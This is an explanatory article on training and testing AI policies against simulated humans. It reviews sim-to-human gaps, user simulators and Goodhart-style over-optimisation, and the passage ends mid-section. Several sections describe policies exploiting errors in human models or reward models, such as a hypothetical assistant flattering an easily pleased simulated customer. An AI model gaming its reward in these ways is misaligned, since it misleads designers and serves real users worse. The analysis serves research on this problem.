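# The gap between simulation and people when a policy is optimised against learned models of human behaviour

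## Optimising a policy against a model of people

Designers of automated systems, such as chat assistants, game partners and schemes for dividing money, often develop them using a computer model of people before trying them on real people. They use this *human model* to train or score a *policy*, a rule that sets what the system does in each situation. This is fast and cheap, but a policy can score well either because it suits people or because it exploits errors in the model, and the designer cannot tell which from the score alone.

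Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used the approach to find a rule for sharing out a common fund. Players in groups of four put coins into the fund, which grew by 60%, and the rule set how much each player got back. They trained neural networks to imitate earlier players and searched for the rule that would win the most votes among these imitations. New human players then tried the learned rule and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule took 54.5% of the votes against the strongest of three standard rivals.

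### Why designers use a stand-in

The search in that study used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Because the program is never shown the right action, it needs many tries to find it. Here the reward came from the simulated players' votes, and training made 10,000 adjustments. Each adjustment used 512 pairs of ten-round games, with one game in each pair played under the rule being trained and the other under a rival rule. In total, training used more than ten million games.

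A group of four people needed 20 to 30 minutes to play one such pair, including a practice game and a short final one. The same training with live players would have taken about five million sessions and 20 million participants, at up to £8 each. Koster and colleagues had roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data. They call training on people online "prohibitively costly and time-consuming".

The proportions are similar in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which trained partners for a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. The study had about 18,000 time steps of people playing together for each kitchen layout. In four of the five layouts, the policy first practised with copies of itself and finished switching to the human model only after three to seven million steps.

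A *simulated user* is a human model that takes a person's place in a conversation. Apart from any effect on cost, using one means that no real person has to deal with a half-trained assistant, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### The four steps

The usual procedure is to collect records of human behaviour, fit a model to them, optimise a policy against that model, and test the policy on new people.

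A model can learn how people react only to situations that the people in its data faced. Koster and colleagues therefore varied both the sharing rule and the players' starting wealth in their pilot games, and ran some of those games under earlier versions of the learned rule.

Researchers most often fit the human model by *behaviour cloning*, a form of supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Each example is a situation from the records, and the answer is what the person did next. The network gives a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. In the sharing game, the network received the four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, kept a memory of earlier rounds, and predicted how many coins, from 0 to 10, a given player would contribute next. (A separate formula predicted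 the votes.) Such a network is a *virtual player*, a human model that takes a person's place in a game. Behaviour cloning reproduces what people do, sensible or not, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the actions that earn the most reward.

To optimise the policy, the designer freezes the human model and builds it into the environment. Carroll and colleagues treat the model's choice of action as part of how the game works, like the time a soup takes to cook. Suh and colleagues formalise the same idea for conversation by treating the user as the environment's transition function, which takes the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply and determines what comes next. During training, an error in the human model is therefore an error in how the environment responds. The policy may also lead the model into situations that its data doesn't cover. The sharing rule could set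 payouts that no recorded player had received, and the virtual players still had to respond to them.

The last step is to test the finished policy on people who took no part in the earlier steps. These people are *held out*, as are any data, experimental conditions or human models that the designer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Koster and colleagues checked their virtual players against the contributions of 384 further players. Two of the wealth distributions in that group had not occurred in the training data, which made the check more demanding. But they also chose the network's size and settings to minimise its error on this group, so the error slightly underestimates what it would be on a new group.

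Testing with a held-out model needs similar care. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and fitted a human model to each part. They trained policies against one model and tested them with the other, which they call the *proxy human*. Both models were fitted by the same method to data from the same pool of players, and the researchers expected them to resemble each other more than either resembled a real person.

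Some teams repeat the process, using the test participants' behaviour to update the human model. Those participants are then no longer held out for testing the next version of the policy.

Done well, the procedure can produce a close match between simulation and people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) applied it to a game about preserving a shared resource, and the outcomes with new participants overlapped almost entirely with those from the virtual players.

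### The gap, and three questions about it

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let J_M(p) be the average score of policy p with the human model and J_H(p) its average score with people, on the same measure. The *simulation-to-human gap* is

G(p) = J_M(p) − J_H(p).

A positive gap means that the policy scored higher in simulation than with people. The gap can be calculated only when both scores use the same measure, which is not always the case in practice. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant whose simulated score, awarded by language models acting as judges, rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, while real participants preferred it to the untrained version in only 50.6% of comparisons. A judge's score cannot be compared directly with a win rate, so these figures do not give a gap, but they do show that the gain in simulation brought almost no improvement with people.

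That answers one of three easily confused questions, which are whether the simulated score is too high, whether the policy still beats the baseline (whatever the designer would otherwise use) with people, and whether the candidate that scores best in simulation is also the best with people. The invented scores below show that the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Each cell gives the score with the model, then the score with people. The designer has trained two candidates, A and B, and A always scores higher in simulation.

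| Case | Baseline | Policy A | Policy B | Gap of A | With people, does A beat the baseline? | With people, is A ahead of B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 40 | 70 / 60 | 60 / 50 | +10 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 55 | 65 / 60 | +15 | yes | no |
| 3 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 45 | 65 / 40 | +25 | no | yes |
| 4 | 50 / 80 | 70 / 75 | 65 / 70 | −5 | no | yes |

In case 1, the model adds ten points to every score, so a prediction of 70 would be too high, but A is still the right choice. Case 2 is a *rank reversal*, in which A scores higher than B with the model but B does better with people. In case 3, the designer correctly picks the better of two candidates, but both are worse than making no change. Case 4 is the least intuitive. The model underrates A, but it underrates the baseline by much more, so A still does worse than the baseline with people.

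A line of algebra covers all four. Writing b for the baseline,

J_H(p) − J_H(b) = [J_M(p) − J_M(b)] − [G(p) − G(b)].

The real improvement is the simulated improvement minus the amount by which the new policy's gap exceeds the baseline's. An error that affects both policies equally cancels out, however large it is. The new policy loses to the baseline exactly when the difference in gaps is larger than the simulated improvement. Replacing b with B gives the condition for a rank reversal. Optimisation is suspect for the same reason. It tends to enlarge the gap of the policy being trained, because it searches for whatever scores well, including errors in the model, but it doesn't change the gap of a fixed baseline.

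Rank reversals occur in real data. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) compared real and simulated users of nine chat programs that recommend films, scoring each conversation by the number of accepted recommendations divided by its length. With a simulated user that worked partly from hand-written rules, the highest-scoring program scored 0.298. The same program scored 0.004 with real users, the lowest of the nine, and they were less satisfied with it than with any other.

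A second simulated user, built on a language model, came much closer to the level of the real scores, but its average error of 0.015 was still nearly as large as the average real score, about 0.018. Its ranking of the programs agreed only weakly with the ranking by real users' satisfaction (a Kendall's tau of 0.366, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite one).

A reversal matters more when the two policies differ more in their performance with people. In robotics, where simulators stand in for physical surroundings, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) weights each mistaken ordering by the difference in real performance, so swapping two nearly equal policies counts for little. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports this measure alongside a rank correlation and a correlation of the scores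 themselves.

An apparent reversal may also come from noise in the real trials. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot policies in each of nine combinations of scene and task, and its simulator ranked them in the same order as the real trials in eight. Each policy had 80 simulated trials but only 20 real ones. With 20 trials, one more or one fewer success changes the real success rate by five percentage points, so two policies of nearly equal quality can easily come out in the wrong order. The same problem arises with human participants, because a designer can run the model until J_M(p) is known almost exactly but can only estimate J_H(p) from as many people as the budget allows.

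### When people do better than their models

There is good evidence of the expected positive gap for simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users, all working with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It had not been trained against any of them in the study, so a gap of 14 points can appear even without optimisation. Because the study used only one assistant, it doesn't show whether simulated users would rank rival assistants differently from people. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to check rankings by having people complete a smaller set of tasks, and to report whether the rankings hold.

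The same experiment also produced negative gaps, with the assistant doing worse with four models built specially to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak grasp of their instructions, which made them play the customer poorly and lowered the assistant's score. A lower score than with people therefore does not show that a simulated user is realistic or usefully strict.

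*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions on the retail part of the same set of tasks. With participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of this pattern may come from sorting the tasks by only five runs each. If the assistant would succeed on a task one time in five over many simulated runs, it still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five in a row (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), which would make a hard task look impossible in simulation. New simulated runs on the selected tasks would show how much of the difference remains.

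People may also cope better than a fixed model because they learn. In the *Overcooked* experiments, policies trained only with copies of themselves (self-play) did badly with the proxy human. With real players, the policy trained against a human model was still ahead overall, but by less. Carroll and colleagues guess that the players learned their partners' rigid habits and adapted, for instance by keeping out of the way of a partner that always took the same route to the serving counter. The proxy human could not learn during play, so it kept colliding. If the guess is right, the simulated scores underestimated the self-play policies more than the policy trained against a human model, which is a milder form of the mechanism in case 4.

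## Choosing a model of people and checking its fidelity

For the proxy human in their *Overcooked* experiments, Carroll and colleagues chose a kind of model that could not learn during play. Designers mostly choose among five kinds of model, which differ in the data they need, whether they learn during the interaction, and whether they represent differences between people.

| Kind of human model | Data it needs | Learns during the interaction? | Covers differences between people? |
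|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | Only the payoffs | Only if the designer gives it beliefs to update | Only if the designer gives agents different goals |
| Cognitive model with a few parameters | Repeated choices by each person | Yes, if its equations describe learning | Yes, with separate parameters for each person |
| Behaviour cloning | Thousands of recorded actions or more | Only through a memory of earlier steps | Partly, if it has such a memory |
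| Language model told to play a user | None, or a few examples | It responds to the conversation so far | Through written personas, which may be inaccurate |
| Language model fine-tuned on users' messages | Thousands of conversations or more | It responds to the conversation so far | It imitates the mix of people in its data |

A *rational agent* picks whichever action brings it the most reward. In the sharing game, each coin in the fund grows to 1.6 coins, so under an equal split among four players, a player gets back 0.4 of every coin contributed. A rational player who cares only about money contributes nothing. Real players usually contribute something, so a sharing rule trained on rational players may not suit real groups. A softer version makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

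P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′)).

Here U(a) is the value of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. This model can represent careless mistakes, but not errors that people make consistently, such as giving too much weight to the latest result.

*Cognitive models* put such habits into equations. A simple model of learning keeps an estimate V of what an option is worth and, after a reward r, changes it to V + α(r − V). With α at 0.2, a reward of 1 moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.6. Someone with a higher α reacts more strongly to the latest result, and researchers can fit a separate α to each person. The model is easy to inspect, but it can't reproduce anything its equations leave out. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information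 Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024), for example, describes each simulated user in a conversation by two numbers, one for patience and one for inclination, the user's general attitude towards completing the task.

Behaviour cloning needs no theory of why people act as they do, but it can blend different people into a player unlike any of them. Suppose that half the players in a game always contribute ten coins and the other half always contribute none. A network that receives only the current round as input gives each choice a probability of one half, so when it plays, it switches between the two from round to round, which none of the real players did. A network with a memory of earlier rounds, such as Koster and colleagues', can infer which type of player it is imitating. Its parameters are still fixed during play, so it adapts to a partner only in ways that people in the training data did.

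A designer can simulate a user with a general language model such as GPT-4o by describing what the user wants and telling the model to write the user's messages. This takes no human data and little effort. But companies train these models to be helpful assistants, so the users they simulate tend to be unusually helpful, clear and patient.

### Training on the user's half of the conversation

A language model can instead learn from what users wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message, or a marker that ended the conversation, from this summary and the conversation so far. The researchers split the data by user, so no one in the test conversations appeared in the training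 data.

One test checks whether a simulated user stays in its role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The larger version of UserLM avoided answering its own question 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable assistant was not necessarily a better simulated user. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation where the real user had ended it.

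Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks in the study, so it's unclear which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users. UserLM also added demands that were not in the task, such as a required name for a function, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Some real users do this too, but the study did not measure how often they would have done it on these tasks.

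UserLM imitates a broad population. A designer who needs to simulate a specific group, such as people who speak English as a second language, would have to train it further on that group's conversations.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with human participants, which the UserLM experiment did not do. Their customer-service tasks came from τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark with requests from airline and shop customers. Participants and simulated users played the customer from written instructions and then rated the assistant in a survey. Zhou and colleagues summarised how closely each simulated user resembled the participants as a score from 0 to 100, the *User-Sim Index*.

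The index is the average of six scores. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of the four averages several counted features. If a feature has the value M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H),

which equals 100 when the values match. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

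The fifth score compares the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with people. Zhou and colleagues group the tasks by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. They subtract this average, the *expected calibration error*, from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's.

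The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. It scored 87.6 for reactions to errors but only 45.1 for communication style. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so a perfect 100 is not a realistic target. Newer and more capable models did not reliably do better. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

UserLM scored only 62.0, although it did well in its developers' own tests. It had been trained on loose summaries of what users wanted, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions. It gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A designer therefore needs to check a simulator again before using it for a different kind of conversation.

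The general-purpose models were mostly too cooperative. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant typed fragments, such as a name and postcode, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three. In another task, the assistant brought up the wrong flight booking. The participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to that booking. The evidence on pushback is weaker than these examples suggest, because the index counts matching words in all of a customer's turns, not just those that follow an error.

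*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. This is similar to giving too much information at once in customer service. The two groups had partly different tasks and assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

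Simulated users also rated the assistant more generously than people did. When Zhou and colleagues asked how human-like it seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale. The benchmark's automatic check requires an exact final state in the database, and participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that it marked as failures. A designer could therefore learn little about whether customers got what they wanted, even from a simulated user that reproduced the official success rate perfectly.

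The index gives equal weight to six different measures, so the model with the highest index is not the best choice for every purpose. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 68.4, well below DeepSeek-V3.1, but it was no worse at matching success rates. Its average error was 8.7 percentage points against DeepSeek's 11.9, a difference within the noise. A designer who only wants to predict success rates has little reason to prefer DeepSeek.

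Better instructions did not fix the problem in a small trial on 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Which simulator, and which people

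A designer who tests with one simulated user also needs to know how much the result depends on which model plays that user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the assistant and the simulated user at the same time could mistake a gain of about nine points from the new simulated user for an improvement in the assistant.

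To compare the simulations with people, participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 retail tasks. The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, and the simulated success rates were off by an average of 15.1 points, some too low and others too high. Across the four countries, the simulated success rates were consistently too high on the easiest tasks.

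The largest differences were between groups within the United States. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates were off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of these participants were in the second group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The simulation produced one success rate for each task, so no amount of tuning could have made it accurate for both American groups.

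Simulated users can also mislead a designer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the assistant alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulated users. With people, the user more often caused the failure, for instance by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A designer who looked only at the simulated failures would probably work on the assistant's execution and neglect its handling of confused customers.

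### Simulated patients and real members of the public

The simulated scores bore some relation to the human ones in customer service, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a case where simulated scores were close to useless. The study asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to read descriptions of medical problems, choose the right level of care (from self-care to calling an ambulance), and name the conditions they had considered. Participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

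The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people using their normal sources. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words and invent no symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using the chatbots.

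The simulated patients also barely helped to show which scenarios cause trouble, which they could have done if this error had been constant. For choosing the level of care, when they scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two to three points higher, depending on the chatbot. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, and for two of the three chatbots they are compatible with no relation. For naming conditions, there was no sign of a relation. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

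The transcripts suggest why people did worse. In 16 of the 30 that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. People also failed to tell the chatbot's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. The simulation covered only the three chatbot groups, so it could not have shown that people were better at naming conditions without a chatbot. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the patient has left out.

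### Why accuracy on recorded data is not enough

A human model can do well on the obvious check, predicting what people did in records held out from training, and still predict badly under a new policy, because the policy changes which situations arise. This change is called *distribution shift*. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time in a situation that makes up 99% of the records, and 50% of the time in the situation that makes up the rest. Its overall error rate is about 2.5%. If a new policy makes the rare situation come up 60% of the time, the error rate rises to about 31%.

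To find such errors, a designer has to test the model with a system unlike the one in its training data. Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google collected data for this test in *ConvApparel* (2026). They had 897 people shop for clothes and randomly assigned each shopping task to one of two assistants. The good assistant was helpful and searched the catalogue properly. The bad one misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a deliberately weakened search. People reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad assistant (0.16 against 0.06).

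The researchers built three simulated users from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions. The second also looked up the three most similar human conversations at each turn and used them as examples. The third was fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages. For the main test, the two that learned from data had access only to conversations with the good assistant, and then talked to the bad one. Both reacted much as people had, showing more frustration, asking more clarifying questions and accepting fewer recommendations. The one with only instructions adapted less. Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient" in a shorter account of the work, also called *ConvApparel*.

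This is good evidence that human data helps a simulated user cope with an unfamiliar assistant, but it covers only one way for an assistant to be bad. The measure of frustration was also indirect, because a language model judged how the user felt by reading the simulated conversations. Meshi and colleagues found that such judgements agreed only weakly with real shoppers' own reports (a Kendall's tau of about 0.17), and that human readers' judgements were no better. The test can therefore show whether a simulated user's visible behaviour changes in the right direction, but little more.

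Another of their checks gave a much worse result. A classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and it gave all three simulated users an average probability of being human of 0.004. Its score didn't separate the simulated users that adapted to the bad assistant from the one that largely failed to. A simpler classifier, which used only single words and pairs of words, was right 92% of the time. Much of the difference therefore lies in word choice, which may hardly affect whether an assistant succeeds.

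### Simulators for training and for evaluation

How much these faults matter depends on whether the simulated user is for training or evaluation, a distinction Bernard and Balog draw. A simulator for training should do what a real user would do in each situation, because the assistant learns from every response. A simulator for evaluation has to predict how well the assistant will perform with people. In the earlier notation, the absolute gap |J_M(p) − J_H(p)| should be below the limit the designer can accept.

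A simulator can meet the second requirement without the first because its errors may cancel. For example, a simulated customer might explain the problem too clearly but give up too soon. The first error raises the assistant's success rate and the second lowers it, so the overall rate may match the rate with real customers. An assistant trained with this customer would still learn the wrong lessons, such as not asking questions and hurrying to finish.

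Bernard and Balog looked for such disagreements in five sets of recorded conversations. For each set, they ranked four simulators on two measures of how similar their behaviour was to that of the recorded users, and on how well they predicted the success rate. In six of the ten comparisons, the similarity ranking was negatively correlated with the prediction ranking. In one set, a simulator that was more similar to the users than another on both measures had an error of 80 percentage points in its predicted success rate, compared with 20 for the other.

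The experiment shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often they would in practice. Only one set, with 25 conversations, recorded whether users had succeeded. For the other sets, the researchers assigned success using a formula based on the patience and inclination scores. Those scores did not influence what the simulated users did next, so some disagreement between behaviour and success was built into the design.

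Similarity to people is also only an indirect measure of a simulator's value for training. The designer wants an assistant that works well with real users, but neither Bernard and Balog nor Meshi and colleagues trained an assistant. Meshi and Goldman call the degree of realism needed for training an open question. Answering it requires training assistants with different simulators and then testing those assistants on people.

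## How optimisation turns a model's errors into false wins

Errors in a model of human behaviour do more damage when a designer optimises a policy against the model. In an ordinary test, some errors raise a policy's score and others lower it, but optimisation favours the policies whose scores the errors raise. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the worst case, called *over-optimisation*, the real score falls as the simulated score keeps rising. A false win can arise in at least five ways, which leave different signs in the data.

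### Selection picks lucky errors

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate policies whose true scores with people are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The human model's error on each policy is also normal and is independent of the true score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so the model is right on average. The variances add, so the simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.07. The highest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected simulated score is about 67.7.

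The winner's true score is lower, because a high simulated score usually comes partly from a favourable error. Write V for the true score, U for the simulated score, and σ_V² and σ_X² for the variances of the true scores and the errors. Gao and colleagues give the expected true score of a policy with simulated score u, which for errors that average zero is

E[V | U = u] = μ + (u − μ) · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

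where μ is the mean true score. The fraction here is one half, so only half of the winner's lead is real, and its true score is about 58.9. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 77.2 in simulation and 63.6 in truth. The gap has grown from about 9 points to about 14, although the human model is the same.

If the baseline scores 60 both in simulation and with people, the best of 100 candidates beats it by 7.7 points in simulation but loses to it by 1.1 points on average with people. A less accurate human model makes the simulated result look even better. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 scores about 78.0 in simulation but only 55.6 with people.

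Running more simulations of the winning policy helps only if it scored well by chance over too few runs, because an error in the human model recurs in every run. The sign of selection is a gap between the simulated and true scores that widens as the designer tries more candidates, even though the model is accurate for a policy picked at random. Selection still helps, because the true score keeps rising with the number of candidates, though more slowly than the simulated score.

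### Rare, large errors can stop the true score from rising

That reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose instead that the human model is exactly right about 999 policies in every 1,000, but overrates the remaining one by 50 points because its behaviour triggers a fault in the model. A search through 100 candidates usually includes no overrated policy, but a search through 10,000 includes about ten, and one of these almost always wins. The larger search therefore raises the winner's average simulated score from about 66 to 107, but lowers its average true score from about 61 to 57.5.

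An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider policies whose simulated score exceeds some threshold. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true score, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true score, the average true score of these policies returns to that of an ordinary policy as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high simulated score almost always comes from one enormous error, whose size is unrelated to the true score. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the true score has no upper limit, the average true score instead rises without limit.

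Designers often try to contain such errors by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average of log(P/P₀) over the new policy's outputs, where P and P₀ are the probabilities that the new and original policies give to an output. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't always work. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can behave like the original nearly all the time but very occasionally produce a hugely overrated output. Its average simulated reward can then be arbitrarily high, and its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with almost no change in true value.

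To find out whether real errors have such heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that score an assistant's replies as a human rater would. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search found overrated texts, but the original assistant was extremely unlikely to write them. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for reward models, but the experiment did not cover simulated users or virtual players, and it measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors.

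It also matters whether the model's errors are independent of the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the strong form in which large errors are more likely where the true value is low, so maximising the measure drives the true value to its minimum. Something similar could happen with an assistant limited to short replies, because every sentence that flatters an easily pleased simulated customer takes the place of one that might solve the problem.

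Good agreement with people on existing data gives little protection against a rare error. In an invented example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator has three possible answers and gives the worst one only 2% of the time. That answer gets the highest reward, but it is so rare that reward and quality are still positively correlated across the generator's normal output. Optimising for reward then makes the worst answer common.

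### Small errors add up over many steps

In a game or conversation, an error in the human model also changes what happens next. Consider an interaction that passes through T states, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. The first state is the same in simulation and with people. After that, the human model's response at each step differs from a person's with probability at most e, when the two are matched as closely as possible. (Formally, e is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and people give to any set of responses.)

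Now imagine a simulated and a real interaction running side by side, matched in this way. By state t, they have had t − 1 chances to part, so the probability that they have parted is at most (t − 1)e. They earn the same reward until they part, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 at each step. Adding up the steps gives

|G(p)| ≤ e · (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = e · T(T − 1)/2.

With e = 0.02, the gap can be as large as 0.9 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 15.6 out of a possible 40 over forty steps. An interaction four times as long has a bound about seventeen times as large.

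*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for conversations and concludes that a simulated user's errors compound quadratically with the number of turns. If the error is constant, the paper's sum over H turns is proportional to H(H + 1)/2, because it also counts the user's reaction to the last reply.

Both results describe the worst case, in which a conversation never recovers after going wrong. Real conversations often do recover, as when a customer clears up a misunderstanding. The quadratic growth also requires a reward at every step. If only the final result counts, the bound depends only on whether the two interactions have diverged by the end, and it is e(T − 1), which grows linearly. Wang, Yuan and colleagues scored only the final document or answer in their experiments, so the quadratic bound is looser than necessary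 for those experiments.

Most importantly, the bound holds only if e is the model's error in the situations that the new policy brings about with real people. Because of distribution shift, e may be much larger there than on the validation set, the records held out to check the model. If e is 0.02 on the validation set but 0.1 under the new policy, the bound for ten steps is 4.5 rather than 0.9. After a first trial, a designer can check whether the model predicts the new participants' responses less well than those in the validation set, and whether the gap is larger in longer interactions.

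*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows one way simulated users fail this test. Researchers often train them with labels that describe a whole recorded conversation, such as whether the user became impatient. The old assistant's behaviour helped determine that outcome, so a simulated user told to be impatient may be impatient with a new assistant that gives no cause for it. With an assistant held out from training, real users refined their requests step by step in 31.7% of cases. A simulator with a fixed label and no information about the assistant did so in 12.5%. A version that took the assistant into account, and whose label could change during the conversation, did so in 31.2%.

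Experiments by Wang, Yuan and colleagues suggest how much a mismatched simulated user can harm training. They trained a small assistant to edit documents and tutor mathematics, using two simulated users. The first was a language model given only written instructions. The second was the same model fine-tuned on conversations in which a much larger model played the user. That larger model also played the user in the final test. Training with the first raised mathematics accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3% but lowered the editing score, which measures overlap with a reference text, from 32.2 to 26.1. Training with the second raised both, to 91.5% and 34.6.

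The assistant would have done better at editing without training against the first simulated user. The advantage of fine-tuning the simulated user is harder to interpret, because no people took part and the fine-tuned version had learned from the same model that served as the test user.

### People respond to the policy itself

A human model can fail in unfamiliar situations even if people's habits stay fixed, but a new policy can also change those habits. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships from past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people made their past decisions with the old policy in mind. When the policy changes, their expectations change too, and the relationships may disappear. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

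Unlike with distribution shift, the model can now be wrong in situations that are common in its data. Suppose a player in the sharing game has ten coins and received eight in the last round. Contributing more makes sense if the player believes that the rule rewards generosity, but it may not if they believe that the rule splits the fund equally. A network that learned only from games with an equal split will get the response wrong under the new rule, however many such rounds it has seen. Correcting this requires either data from games with different rules or a model that represents what players expect.

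*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health measures. The measures slow the outbreak, so the forecast looks wrong.

Applied to policies, the theory gives a useful definition. Let M(q) be an accurate model of how people behave once they are used to policy q. A policy p* is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the behaviour that it produces:

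J_{M(p*)}(p*) ≥ J_{M(p*)}(p) for every policy p.

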